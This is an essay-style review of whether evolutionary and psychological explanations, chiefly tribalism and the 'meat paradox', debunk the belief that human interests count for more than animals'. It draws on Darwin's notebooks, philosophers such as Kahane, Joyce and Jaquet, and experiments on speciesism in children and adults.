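# Is the belief that humans are special discredited by its evolutionary origin?

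## The belief that humans are special and how a belief can be debunked

Most people believe that humans stand apart from other animals. They may think that a human life matters more than a dog's, that only humans can reason and speak, or that the world exists for the sake of humans. Evolutionary biology and psychology now offer explanations for such beliefs, and some philosophers argue that these explanations take away the belief's support. Suppose people believe that humans are special because the belief, or a wider habit of mind behind it, helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Then the strength of their conviction and the number of people who share it are poor evidence that the belief is true.

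A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how it came about. Natural selection shaped the minds that discovered natural selection, and Charles Darwin wondered late in life whether a mind with such a history could be trusted on large questions. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit any belief, it might also discredit the theory of evolution, which is one of the argument's own premises. Anyone who uses the argument against the belief that humans are special therefore has to explain what is wrong with the origin of that particular belief, and why the same fault does not discredit everything else we believe.

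### Three versions of the belief

The moral version is the human-priority belief, which holds that human interests count for more than the like interests of other animals. Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, imagines a cat, Kate, who would benefit from a nap exactly as much as a man, Hugh, would benefit from a bath. Someone who gives Hugh's bath more weight because he is human holds the human-priority belief. Saving a man before a mouse because the man has more to lose doesn't require this belief, since the two interests differ in size. Giving different weight to like interests because of species is speciesism. Some authors define speciesism as wrong, but then nobody could ask whether it is defensible, so it is better to use the word as a plain description.

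The belief that humans have capacities that other animals lack, such as language or self-consciousness, is a factual claim that we can test by studying other animals. People may have believed that only humans have grammar because it flattered them, but a careful comparison with other animals could still show that they were right.

In the cosmic version of the belief, humans have a special purpose, usually because a creator had them in mind. Whether this is true depends on whether there is a creator or a purpose at all, and on whether the best account of human origins needs one, so comparing species can't settle it. Natural selection removes one old reason for the belief by explaining human beings without special intervention, although a religious believer can reply that a god may work through natural selection.

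People often run the three together in ordinary thought, saying that humans matter more because they are rational or because God made them in his image. But most people's priorities do not follow rationality. Some humans have severe mental disabilities and capacities that do not exceed those of many animals, yet nobody proposes to farm them for food. Jaquet takes this as evidence that people favour the species, whatever the capacities of the individual. Someone could accept every finding about the human mind and still wonder whether a given amount of pain counts for less in a pig. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, similarly separates two disputes that writers on animals tend to confuse, one over whether there is a moral ranking of species and the other over whether members of different species have different interests.

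This section focuses on the moral version because outside evidence for it is hardest to find and people rely most on intuition, an immediate sense that something is true, to support it. The American judge Richard Posner, whom Jaquet quotes, called his own preference for humans "a moral intuition deeper than any reason that could be given for it". Opponents of speciesism have intuitions too. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* made the word "speciesism" famous, holds that like interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has replied that a speciesist may find it just as plausible that it matters whose pain it is. Singer himself draws a moral line between creatures that can feel and things that cannot, and Kagan doubts that anything except intuition supports that line either. Hopster thinks debunking arguments offer a way to resolve this disagreement, because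 a third party can use them to examine where each intuition came from and whether that source is reliable.

### Darwin's notebooks

The suspicion that people's high opinion of their own species has discreditable sources is as old as evolutionary theory. In 1838 Darwin wrote in *Notebook C*, one of the private notebooks on the origin of species he kept after the *Beagle* voyage, that humans are arrogant enough to think themselves "a great work worthy the interposition of a deity". It was humbler and, he believed, truer to think of them as "created from animals". He filled the notebook between February and July of that year, before he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population in late September and more than twenty years before he published *On the Origin of Species*.

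Darwin's remark is about the cosmic version of the belief. It attributes the belief to arrogance, but his case that the humbler view is "truer" rests on a rival account of where humans came from, not on that motive. He was more cautious about human capacities. In the preceding notebook, *Notebook B*, he granted a "wide gap between man & next animals in mind", wider than the gap in bodily structure, but added that the step from plants to thinking animals was greater still.

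Another line in the same notebook comes closest to a modern debunking argument. Darwin wrote that people do not like to think of animals "whom we have made our slaves" as equals, and in the next sentence he compared such people with slaveholders who wish to regard black people as a different kind. On this view, people first use animals and then form a low opinion of them because it is convenient. Darwin gave no evidence for this beyond the comparison. Psychologists have since tested related ideas about loyalty to one's own group and the discomfort of eating animals one is fond of.

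### The structure of a debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out the form that most later writers use. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- *Causal premise.* Some process X explains why a person believes that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process.
- *Conclusion.* The person's belief that p is unjustified.

An off-track process produces beliefs on a subject without responding to the truth about it. The simplest example is deciding whether to believe something by tossing a coin. The belief may turn out true, but the toss has no connection with what makes it true. Most off-track processes are less random. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

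The causal premise requires more than a cause that is irrelevant to the belief's truth, since nearly every belief has one. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. The off-track process has to explain the belief so fully that nothing responsive to the truth helps explain it. It also has to explain why the person still holds the belief. Someone may acquire an opinion out of vanity, go looking for reasons, find good ones, and keep the opinion because of them. Explaining only how the opinion began does not debunk it.

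The debunker does not need to know the evolutionary history in detail. Kahane points out that it is enough if some such history is likely. Defenders of a moral intuition also do not help their case by showing that the underlying disposition spread by chance, or as a by-product of something else, instead of by natural selection, because that would make the process even more like tossing a coin.

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce's 2006 book *The Evolution of Morality*, and Sinclair quotes it at length in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo, and another that makes them believe he lost. You have always believed he lost. Then you discover that somebody once slipped you the "lost" pill.

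In the schema's terms, the pill explains your belief. What happened at Waterloo has no influence on which pill you swallowed, and with the other pill you would have been just as sure of the opposite. So the belief, as you now hold it, is unjustified. The example is useful because Napoleon did lose, which shows that a belief can be true even when the believer has no justification for it. You can fix this by reading a history of the battle. If you then come to believe again that Napoleon lost, you will have a reason that doesn't depend on the pill.

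Evolution at most gave people a capacity for moral thought, or tendencies to think along certain lines, so it is not much like a pill that implants a single belief. Upbringing and reflection then shaped people's particular beliefs. Joyce saw this problem and described a second drug, a "concept pill", which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general. Which beliefs they form depends on random triggers in their surroundings. Sinclair reports that Joyce thinks these beliefs are no better justified than those caused by the first pill. That seems right, but only because the triggers have nothing to do with Napoleon. If the trigger were a dispatch from the battlefield, the belief might be justified despite the pill. For any evolved tendency to favour humans, the question is likewise whether later learning and reflection put people in touch with the truth or only added more influences unrelated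 to it.

To use the schema against the human-priority belief, a debunker has to show that some such tendency explains why people find it obvious that humans matter more, and that the tendency would have made this seem obvious whether or not it was true. In the pill example, anyone who worries about Waterloo can check the records, but it is much less clear what someone who worries about the moral standing of pigs could check, other than more moral intuitions.

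### Unjustified, but not false

A common reply to arguments like these is that they commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. This charge is sometimes fair. Kahane gives the example of a medical hypothesis about Karl Marx, who had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease led to Marx's views on alienation, it would be absurd to conclude that those views are wrong, because Marx gave reasons for them and a critic has to find the flaws in those reasons.

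A debunking argument avoids the fallacy by drawing a conclusion only about the believer's justification, which leaves open whether the belief is true. It works best where there are no further reasons to examine. Marx's readers can turn from his skin to his arguments, but when a belief rests on intuition alone, explaining the intuition explains the belief's only support. Defenders of human priority tend to fall back on intuition, as Posner did, which leaves their belief more open to debunking. Some philosophers do offer further arguments, for example that humans belong to a kind whose typical members are persons. Jaquet regards these as attempts to make sense of a conviction people already have, and doubts that their principles are any more obvious than the conviction itself. If Jaquet is wrong about even one of these arguments, the human-priority belief could survive the loss of the intuition.

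Epistemologists call information that takes away a person's justification for a belief a defeater, and following John Pollock they distinguish two kinds. Jaquet illustrates both with a story about Pam, who comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo at the kitchen table. Then she remembers eating hallucinogenic mushrooms of a kind that makes people see marsupials. The memory gives her an undercutting defeater, because it removes her reason for believing in the kangaroo without showing that there is no kangaroo. If she also had a perfectly reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent all night, the silence would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that no kangaroo broke in.

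Debunking arguments supply undercutting defeaters, so accepting one against the human-priority belief removes a reason for thinking that humans matter more without yet giving a reason for thinking that they matter equally. Kahane allows that the case for the opposite view may improve, but only by comparison, and notes that the opposite view may have a debunking explanation too. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) is similarly restrained about morality in general, holding that the most promising argument from its evolutionary origins is one that shifts the burden of proof to those who think that moral beliefs are justified.

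### How far the argument reaches

A local debunking argument targets some of the beliefs in a domain, while a global one targets all of them, or even all beliefs of any kind. The argument against human priority is local. It does not challenge the beliefs that cruelty is wrong and that suffering is bad, and it must not, because critics of speciesism usually want to argue that animal suffering counts. The best-known global arguments in ethics come from Joyce and Sharon Street, who start from the evolution of moral or evaluative thinking as a whole. Jaquet sets these arguments aside at the outset and assumes that some moral beliefs are justified.

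Kahane objects that local debunkers are not entitled to that assumption until they can answer the global argument, and he shows how easily a local argument spreads to beliefs the debunker wants to keep. The psychologist Joshua Greene has suggested that people feel little for distant children in need only because their ancestors never dealt with anyone far away, and he is uncomfortable letting an accident of evolution excuse neglect. But concern for nearby children also has an evolutionary explanation. Someone who distrusts the difference in feeling can remove it by caring about all the children or about none. A person who has stopped trusting the intuition that humans matter more than animals faces the same choice. To raise animals to the level of humans, that person needs some reason to trust the concern for humans, which is at least as likely to have evolved as the intuition.

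Philosophers also disagree about what kind of moral truth a debunker has to believe in. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, describes realism about values as the typical target of evolutionary arguments. On a realist view, whether humans matter more does not depend on how people feel about it, so evolved feelings could miss the truth completely. Kahane goes further and holds that the arguments have force only against people who accept such an objective view. If human values are the source of moral truth, there is no independent truth for them to miss. A philosopher who gave up realism could then keep a belief that a realist with the same intuitions would have to drop, which Kahane admits is odd.

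Sinclair thinks a debunker needs to assume much less, only that moral judgments can be justified or unjustified. Many people who reject realism accept that. They may say, for example, that a sound moral judgment is one a person would keep after full and careful reflection, and a person who learned that their preference for humans came from self-interest might well give it up. So a non-realist can have grounds for distrusting the human-priority belief, but those grounds depend on what people would think once they knew its history. The realist's difficulty remains even if everyone, fully informed, feels exactly as before.

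## Group loyalty and meat-eating as causes of the belief

Jaquet has published two debunking arguments against the human-priority belief. One traces the belief to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. The other traces it to the discomfort people feel because they are fond of animals and also eat them. The arguments draw on separate bodies of research, and only the argument from tribalism depends on evolution.

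### Humans as a tribe

Tribalism is familiar from nations, religions and football clubs. Joshua Greene, whom Jaquet quotes, describes it as "selfishness at the level of the group". But a debunker needs to explain a moral belief, and people can favour their own group without thinking that it deserves to be favoured. Jaquet therefore relies on the philosopher Édouard Machery, who counts certain moral beliefs as part of tribalism. On Machery's account, people give outsiders less and also come to think that they owe them less.

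The process has three steps. People notice which groups matter around them. They sort individuals into members and outsiders by markers such as skin colour, language and clothing. Then they treat the two groups differently. They assume outsiders are all alike in some deep way, credit them with less refined minds and feelings, give their interests less weight, and adopt moral beliefs that would justify this treatment.

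In minimal-group experiments, psychologists divide strangers into groups that have no history and no reason for rivalry, and the strangers still favour their own group. In 1973 Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel openly split their participants at random and asked each to share out money anonymously among the others. Participants cared more about how far their group came out ahead than about how much it received, and would accept less for their own members to widen the gap. Jaquet admits that the stakes were small and nobody was seriously harmed. But he infers that if a random split can produce this much favouritism, the divisions people live with every day will produce a good deal more.

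Few divisions are as noticeable as the one between humans and other animals. Individuals are also easy to sort into the two groups, because our closest relatives are extinct, so nobody meets a creature that might or might not be human. People also assume that animals have a common nature, deny them agency and sophisticated emotions, and give their interests less weight. Jaquet concludes that our attitudes to animals are what we should expect if tribalism shaped them.

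The fit is less impressive than it looks, because some of these attitudes may be correct. Prejudice is a good explanation of why someone would think that foreigners have cruder emotions than their own compatriots, since that belief is almost certainly wrong. But someone who thinks that a sheep has cruder emotions than a human may have learned this by observing sheep. To find favouritism, researchers have to look at cases where the animal's capacities are at least as great as the human's. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, ask whether people put humans first because of a perceived difference in mental capacity or merely because they favour their own species. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews studies in which people thought humans deserved more protection even when the animals had higher cognitive capacities, and even when the humans could not suffer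 at all. This is good evidence that species membership itself matters to people, but it doesn't show why. Religious teaching or the law could produce the same pattern as tribal feeling.

### Are animals an outgroup?

Jaquet cites word-matching studies by Tendayi Viki and colleagues as direct evidence that people treat animals as outsiders. In one study, British participants received a sheet of English names, such as Edward and Mary, and a sheet of French names, such as Armand and Yvette. Beside the names was a list of words related to humans ("person", "citizen") and animals ("pet", "wild"). Participants drew a line from each name to the word that suited it best, and they matched the French names with animal words more often than the English names. Viki, Winchester and colleagues, in *Beyond secondary emotions*, got a similar result from a reaction-time test. Their last study used both positive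 and negative words, and participants still linked the human words more with their own group, so the effect was not just a tendency to link their own group with positive words.

Viki and colleagues, however, were studying how people see other people, not animals. Their results show that people associate "foreign" with "animal". People might do this because they see both foreigners and animals as outsiders, but the results would fit equally well if people already ranked animals low, for whatever reason, and drew on that ranking when they thought about the French. In that case, the studies don't explain why people rank animals low.

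In related research, many psychologists have tested whether people deny outsiders the emotions that seem unique to humans, such as guilt and hope. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, examined 152 such studies and found that in 79.6 per cent of them the "uniquely human" emotions were also the more considerate ones. Participants who seemed to be rating outsiders as less human may therefore only have been rating them as less considerate. The review left out studies that used words like "citizen", so it is not direct evidence against Viki's. But Viki's precaution of using both positive and negative words may not remove the problem, since guilt is unpleasant to feel but still a considerate emotion.

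In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism. They report that it is a stable trait that varies widely between people and goes along with other prejudices. Other researchers have found the same for racism, sexism and homophobia. Jaquet thinks a common root in tribalism would explain this, because psychologists already explain much prejudice among humans that way.

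A liking for hierarchy could also be the common cause. Psychologists call this social dominance orientation and measure it by asking, for example, whether a good society needs some groups to rank above others. It too correlates with racism, homophobia and speciesism, which Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026) give as a reason for measuring it in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*. A person who likes hierarchy might rank humans above animals without any special loyalty to humans. Even with better data, the correlations would only help explain why some people are more speciesist than others, whereas the debunker wants to know why nearly everyone is speciesist to some degree.

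Jaquet finds further support in how people rank animals. People feel more empathy for an abused animal the more closely related it is to humans, and they treat apes differently from armadillos. Tribalism would explain this if people see animals that resemble us as closer to their group. But the belief that apes have richer minds than armadillos would also explain it. Dogs are no more closely related to us than pigs are, and their higher standing has more to do with living in our homes. Jaquet accepts that resemblance is only one of several factors.

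Loyalty to humans also differs from the belief that humans count for more, which is what Jaquet wants to explain. Most parents put their own children first without supposing that their children matter more than other people's from everyone's point of view. Jaquet (2023), in *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, makes the same point against philosophers who defend human priority as a kind of loyalty, arguing that your friends do not have a higher moral status just because you should treat them better. By the same reasoning, we might expect tribal feeling to make us think that humans come first for us, not that they count for more. Jaquet can reply that tribalism often does produce the stronger belief, since racists typically say that their race matters more, not just that it matters more to them.

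### Two grounds for distrusting tribalism

Even if tribalism shapes the belief, the epistemic premise needs a defence, because a nasty habit of mind could lead to true conclusions. Jaquet gives two reasons for thinking that tribalism does not.

One reason is that tribalism evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. For at least 50,000 years, and perhaps 100,000, humans lived in societies of a few thousand people, too many for everyone to know everyone else. A tendency to recognise fellow members and trust them on sight would have helped people cooperate. Jaquet adds that in-group favouritism appears in every culture and early in life, and that in some mathematical models altruism within groups could not have evolved without hostility between them. Researchers disagree about whether tribalism is an adaptation or a by-product of something else, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer.

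Jaquet explains how a disposition for dealing with rival tribes could also affect how people regard pigs. On this account, the disposition responds to whichever group stands out, rather than to tribes as such. That group used to be the tribe and is now more often a nation, a race or a religion, but it can also be a species. Evolution therefore led people to draw a line somewhere and favour their own side of it, but did not determine where they would draw it.

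Tribalism also tends to distort judgement, and here Jaquet's reasoning doesn't depend on evolution. His main example is racism. In one well-known experiment, employers received equally good job applications, and those with typically white names got 50 per cent more interview invitations than those with typically black names. An analysis of twelve seasons of American professional basketball found that black and white referees were both more likely to call fouls on players of the other race. If the same tendency causes the belief that humans matter more, we should distrust that belief too.

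These are mostly errors of fact, about who is qualified or who committed a foul. The human-priority belief is a moral belief, and Jaquet concedes that the moral mistakes of tribalism are harder to study, since few people will tell a researcher that black lives matter less. Some people do believe this, though, and group favouritism is the obvious explanation. A defender of tribalism might point to partial beliefs that look true, such as the belief that we owe more to our friends and families than to strangers. Jaquet replies that these come from other evolved mechanisms, which concern kin and reciprocal favours, and that in any case we shouldn't assume they are true. This reply works better for families than for larger groups. Many people think they have some special duties to their fellow citizens. If they are right, tribalism has produced at least one true moral belief as well as the racist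 ones, and nobody has a neutral way to count how many of its moral beliefs are true and how many are false.

### The meat paradox

Jaquet's other causal premise concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with what they believe. Smokers who know that smoking is harmful can relieve this discomfort by quitting, but many find it easier to decide that the evidence is weak or that everyone has to die of something.

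Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, applies this to meat. Most meat-eaters believe, at some level, that eating meat harms animals, that they don't need to eat it (or not so much of it), and that harming animals without need is wrong. Together these beliefs imply that they should stop or cut down, but most of them do neither. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. Some people resolve the conflict by giving up meat. *Universal Truths about Reducing Meat Consumption?*, a review of attempts to change people's diets, describes interventions that put a picture of the animal next to the dish, hoping to make people uncomfortable enough to eat less meat. People can also resolve the conflict by changing one of the beliefs.

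There is good evidence that meat-eaters adjust their beliefs about animals. Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts, and those who had eaten the beef then credited animals with fewer mental capacities and a lower moral status. Brock Bastian and colleagues showed people pictures of a cow and a sheep and told them that one would spend its time grazing and the other would go to an abattoir. Participants credited the animal bound for the abattoir with less of a mind. Bastian's study had only 66 participants, but Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated it in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* with 959 American meat-eaters, who rated each animal for fifteen capacities from hunger to planning. They found the same effect at a slightly smaller size (*d* = 0.30, against 0.40 in the original; researchers usually call 0.2 small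 and 0.5 medium).

In four experiments, Rothgerber's *Efforts to overcome vegetarian-induced dissonance among meat eaters* (2014) found that meat-eaters also used such defences more when they had to think about vegetarians who were sincere and consistent, or who seemed likely to disapprove of them.

Nearly all of this research, though, is about beliefs other than the human-priority belief. A man who persuades himself that cows feel little pain is mistaken about cows, but he may still think that a cow's pain would matter as much as an equal human pain. He does not need the human-priority belief to eat beef comfortably. Jaquet noticed this gap and ran new experiments with Florian Cova, another philosopher, to find out whether dissonance also affects how much moral weight people give to the equal interests of animals and humans.

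### Three experiments on human priority

Jaquet and Cova recruited participants online for three studies with the same design. They first asked people whether and how often they ate meat, which let them exclude vegetarians and remind everyone else of their own habits. Each participant then read a short text. A randomly chosen group read one that highlighted the ethical case against meat, and a control group read one that did not. Finally, participants rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). Nine measured speciesism, such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals".

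In the first study, participants read about an imaginary vegetarian who had given up meat either for ethical reasons or for health. In the second, they read about either the lives of farm animals or growing grain. In the third, they read either an argument that everyone should become vegetarian because eating meat harms animals needlessly, or a passage on the health benefits of eating less meat.

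In all three studies, the people who had read the ethical material agreed more with the speciesist statements than the control groups did. Hill and Bertrand (2020) report in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* that average scores were between 3.6 and 3.8 in the control groups and between 3.8 and 4.2 in the groups that read the material. Surprisingly, an argument for taking animals seriously made people take them less seriously. The effect was modest, at most 0.6 of a point, and the control groups were already just above 3.5, the middle of the scale.

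The results might reflect stubbornness rather than dissonance, since people often hold their views more firmly when lectured, and Jaquet and Cova's questionnaire didn't measure discomfort. The second study makes this less likely, because its participants read a description of farms and no argument. The discomfort might also have prompted honest reflection that led people to the truth. Jaquet doubts this, arguing that the same discomfort leads people to conclude that farm animals feel no pain and that humans can't do without meat, which nobody would conclude by weighing the evidence. This is a reasonable guess about the moral belief, but people can reason badly about nutrition and still reason well about ethics.

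### Does dissonance cause the belief or only strengthen it?

The experiments show that dissonance can strengthen the human-priority belief. Jaquet makes the stronger claim that dissonance is the belief's main cause. An obvious objection is that the control groups also leaned towards the speciesist side, though nobody had tried to make them uncomfortable. Jaquet answers that they were uncomfortable anyway, because they were meat-eaters who had just answered questions about how much meat they ate. On this view, the ethical texts increased dissonance that was already there.

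He supports this with the 81 vegetarians who had also filled in the questionnaire. Their average was about 2, or "rather disagree". If dissonance from eating meat makes people speciesist, people who don't eat it should score low. Among the meat-eaters, too, those who ate more meat were more speciesist. Pooling all three studies, Jaquet and Cova found a correlation of .17 between how often people ate meat and their speciesism scores. This is a weak link: squaring it shows that only about 3 per cent of the variation in speciesism goes along with differences in meat-eating. The correlation between eating meat and believing that meat is necessary was much higher, at .43. Meat-eaters who need an excuse seem more inclined to say that they have to eat meat than that animals matter less.

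Hill and Bertrand think the data fit equally well with the view that people are speciesist to begin with and dissonance makes them more so. They imagine the same study in the United States before the Civil War, with statements about white and black people in place of humans and animals. Slave-owners who have first read a moral argument against slavery average 5, other slave-owners average 4, and people who own no slaves average 2. Nobody would conclude that owning slaves was the main cause of racism. A person who only "rather disagrees" with such a statement is still a racist, and if that person has no slaves to feel guilty about, the racism must have another cause. By the same reasoning, vegetarians who score 2 are still somewhat speciesist, and their speciesism can't come from eating meat.

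Most people in Western countries would be appalled to eat a dog, yet they think that dogs matter less than humans. Hill and Bertrand say we should expect this if dissonance merely adds to a belief that people already hold.

The slavery example proves somewhat less than they want. Racism among people who owned no slaves might still have come from slavery. Slave-owners could have developed a convenient opinion and passed it on to their neighbours, much as Darwin suspected in his notebook. In the same way, a belief that began as an excuse for eating animals could spread through a whole society and reach its vegetarians, most of whom grew up among people who ate meat. Dissonance could then be the origin of the belief even if not everyone who holds it feels dissonance. Neither side has tested this possibility.

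Vegetarians are an awkward comparison group for both sides. They may really reject the statements altogether but avoid the end of the scale, as people filling in questionnaires often do. Hill and Bertrand reply that the questionnaire is then too imprecise to distinguish between the two accounts. Alternatively, vegetarians who eat eggs and dairy may have some dissonance of their own. Hill and Bertrand also suggest that vegetarians may have put so much effort into their cause that they exaggerate how much animals matter. If so, the gap between vegetarians and meat-eaters partly reflects wishful thinking by vegetarians and overstates the effect of eating meat on people's judgment.

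### Which comes first, the diet or the belief?

The vegetarians' low scores may have a simpler explanation. People who think that animals matter are more likely to stop eating them, so the belief may explain the diet rather than the reverse. Jaquet answers with cases in which people's opinions of an animal follow their interests. Many who condemn bullfighting and cockfighting tolerate what happens to calves and chickens, which belong to the same species as the bulls and cocks. In an experiment by Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan, participants' view of an animal's moral standing was affected by learning that it was intelligent when the animal was a tapir but not when it was a pig, although they agreed in the abstract that intelligence matters. These examples show that self-interest distorts moral judgment about animals. But they compare one animal with another, and people who eat pigs may already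 have ranked both pigs and tapirs below humans.

Wilks and colleagues ran a more direct test, surveying 385 American adults. Of these, 111 had become vegetarian before the age of ten in a family that ate meat, 97 had been vegetarian as children along with someone in their family, and 177 had grown up eating meat. If low speciesism leads to vegetarianism but vegetarianism does not lower speciesism, only those who chose the diet for themselves should be less speciesist than those who grew up eating meat. Both vegetarian groups were. On a scale from 1 to 7, speciesism averaged 1.29 among those who had chosen vegetarianism alone, 1.51 among those who had been vegetarian with family and 2.19 among those who had grown up eating meat. The difference between the two vegetarian groups was not statistically significant.

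People who grow up without meat seem to give humans less priority over other animals, whoever chose their diet. This partly supports Jaquet. But vegetarian parents also pass on their values, and the survey doesn't separate the effect of those values from the effect of diet. Wilks and colleagues also recruited partly through online vegetarian communities, and their participants were unusually liberal and irreligious. This may be why even those who had grown up eating meat rejected speciesism so firmly. The differences hardly appeared when the researchers studied children.

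### What the questionnaires measured

Hopster objects that Jaquet at one point defines the speciesist belief too broadly, a complaint that applies to most of this research. On Jaquet's definition, anyone who sees a morally relevant difference between humans and animals holds the belief. That includes Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, who thinks death is usually a greater loss for a being that is aware of its own life over time, and therefore a greater loss for most humans than for most animals. Hopster concludes that the argument, as Jaquet first put it, does not address the dispute between Singer and his opponents, which is only about *like* interests.

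The definition is easy to fix, and Jaquet's later paper on tribalism refers to like interests throughout, but the questionnaire is harder to fix because the data have already been collected. Someone might agree that "When human interests conflict with animal interests, human interests should always be given priority" because they believe that humans nearly always have more at stake, while still giving equal weight to equal stakes. Hopster warns that surveys will count such a person as a speciesist. The opposite mistake is also possible because, as Hill and Bertrand point out, a person can reject a statement containing "always" and still think that humans should sometimes come first merely for being human. One of the statements comes close to the point at issue by denying animals the same rights as humans "with comparable mental capacities", but it is about rights, not the weight of interests.

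Hopster adds that few people have thought about these principles before a researcher asks about them. A questionnaire records their first reactions, and answering it may also change their minds. First reactions are useful to a debunker, who wants to know where an intuition comes from. But they are a poor guide to what people would say after an hour's conversation, and philosophers such as Shelly Kagan defend the considered belief.

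### How much each cause explains

The evidence about dissonance is of a better kind than the evidence about group loyalty, because it comes from experiments that changed one thing and measured the effect on the belief. But the belief changed only a little, and people already held it before the experiments began. The dissonance explanation also assumes that people eat animals and not each other, which already puts humans first, at least in practice. It is most convincing as an explanation of why meat-eaters grow more insistent under pressure and why people judge pigs less favourably than tapirs. As Hopster says, the meat paradox may be one reason for people's speciesism, but its influence is hard to estimate.

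Jaquet's fallback position is that any influence unconnected to the truth weakens a belief, even if it is not the main cause. Hill and Bertrand reply that almost every belief has some such influence. If another process could produce the human-priority belief without meat-eating, we need to know whether that process is also unconnected to the truth, and we can't learn that from the dissonance experiments.

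Tribalism may be that other process. It would apply to vegetarians as much as to anyone else, and it would explain why people rank dogs below humans. In his paper on tribalism, Jaquet argues that tribalism and dissonance may each add to people's confidence in human priority, and he proposes to subtract what each contributes. However, nobody has measured the contribution of tribalism. His evidence for it is that people treat animals and human outsiders in similar ways, and that speciesism correlates with other prejudices. None of it comes from an experiment that changed how strongly people felt they belonged to a human group and then measured how much they thought animals matter. Tribalism could therefore explain a large part of the belief, but the evidence that it does is weaker than the evidence for the small effect of dissonance. Teaching and tradition may also contribute, and some people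 may hold the belief because they have thought about it.

The two causes also differ in how they relate to evolution. Hopster calls the dissonance argument an evolutionary debunking argument, but Jaquet classes it as a non-evolutionary one. The capacity for dissonance may well have evolved, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It is that people believe humans are special because the belief lets them eat meat comfortably. Even the case against tribalism is only half evolutionary, since tribalism has produced racist beliefs, which would count against it even if it had arisen last century. A critic of speciesism could therefore argue without appealing to evolution at all. An evolutionary history would add a reason to expect some bias towards humans in everyone, including people who have never eaten meat and children too young to have learned it from their parents.

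## What children's judgments show about an evolved origin

If natural selection gave people a tendency to put humans first, we might expect to find it in young children, who know little about farming or religious doctrine. Psychologists have recently given children and adults the same moral dilemmas, and the children favoured humans much less than the adults did. Some of these researchers conclude that people learn from their society to believe that humans come first. If so, a debunker can't just assume that evolution explains the belief.

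### Sinking boats

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2020), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked American adults and children aged 5 to 9 to imagine two sinking boats. One boat carried people and the other dogs or pigs, with between one and a hundred on each. Nobody on board could swim, and participants could save only one boat or say they couldn't decide. The researchers recruited 622 people for two studies and analysed the answers of 554. Most of those excluded had failed simple checks, such as a choice between one person and ten plates, or were outside the age range.

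In the first study, 71 per cent of the 207 children saved a hundred dogs over one human, whereas 61 per cent of the 222 adults saved the human. (The abstract's phrase "almost all adults" is too strong for this choice.) Someone who saves a hundred dogs may still think that a human counts for fifty times as much as a dog, so the one-to-one choices are more informative. Given one human and one dog, 35 per cent of the children saved the human, 28 per cent saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among the adults, 85 per cent saved the human and 8 per cent the dog. Children favoured a human over a pig by 57 per cent to 18, but adults did so by 93 per cent to 3.

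To check whether the children were just saying which animals they liked, the second study asked 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do. The gap between children and adults was about as large as before, although this time the children also slightly favoured humans over dogs. In the first study, children and adults gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer, so the children were not overrating animal minds.

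Wilks and colleagues expected the preference for humans to grow between the ages of 5 and 9, but found no such trend. They concluded that the strong adult preference appears later and that people probably acquire it socially, perhaps in adolescence, when they learn how their society uses animals. They acknowledged that young children may already have a mild bias towards humans.

The boat dilemmas don't quite measure the belief that a human's interests matter more than an animal's similar interests. An adult might save the human because a human usually has more years to live and more people who would grieve, and a child might not think of this. Fondness for dogs also seems to have affected the results. In the first study, children who regularly spent time with dogs leaned towards saving the dogs, while other children leaned towards saving the humans.

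The difference between children and adults also appears outside the United States. In *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) gave 170 Polish children aged 6 to 9 a toy railway with Lego figures and asked them to steer a runaway train towards either people or animals. The researchers had reasons to expect more speciesism in Poland than in the United States, and all the children attended Catholic religion classes at school. The children still favoured humans less than Polish adults did, both on the railway and when giving away a snack. Children and adults alike favoured humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs, which counts against the idea that people rank animals by how closely they resemble us.

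### Separating species from intelligence

In one experiment in *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues asked 250 American adults who should get a life-saving medicine, a mentally impaired human or a chimpanzee. Each patient had either lower or higher mental capacity, but the researchers stressed that all of them could suffer equally. When both patients had the higher capacity, 78 per cent favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 66 per cent still favoured the human and 14 per cent favoured the chimpanzee.

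When another 253 participants considered chimpanzees that scientists had enhanced to human intelligence or beyond, 70 per cent favoured a human over an equally intelligent chimpanzee and 53 per cent favoured a human over a more intelligent one. So for most adults species matters in its own right, but intelligence matters too.

Later experiments in the same paper asked whom a non-human should save. Many participants thought that all individuals should put their own species first. On this view, an intelligent alien would be right to save another alien before a human. Only some participants treated humans as more valuable from everyone's point of view. So many people who choose to save the human may be expressing loyalty to their own species rather than the belief that humans are special.

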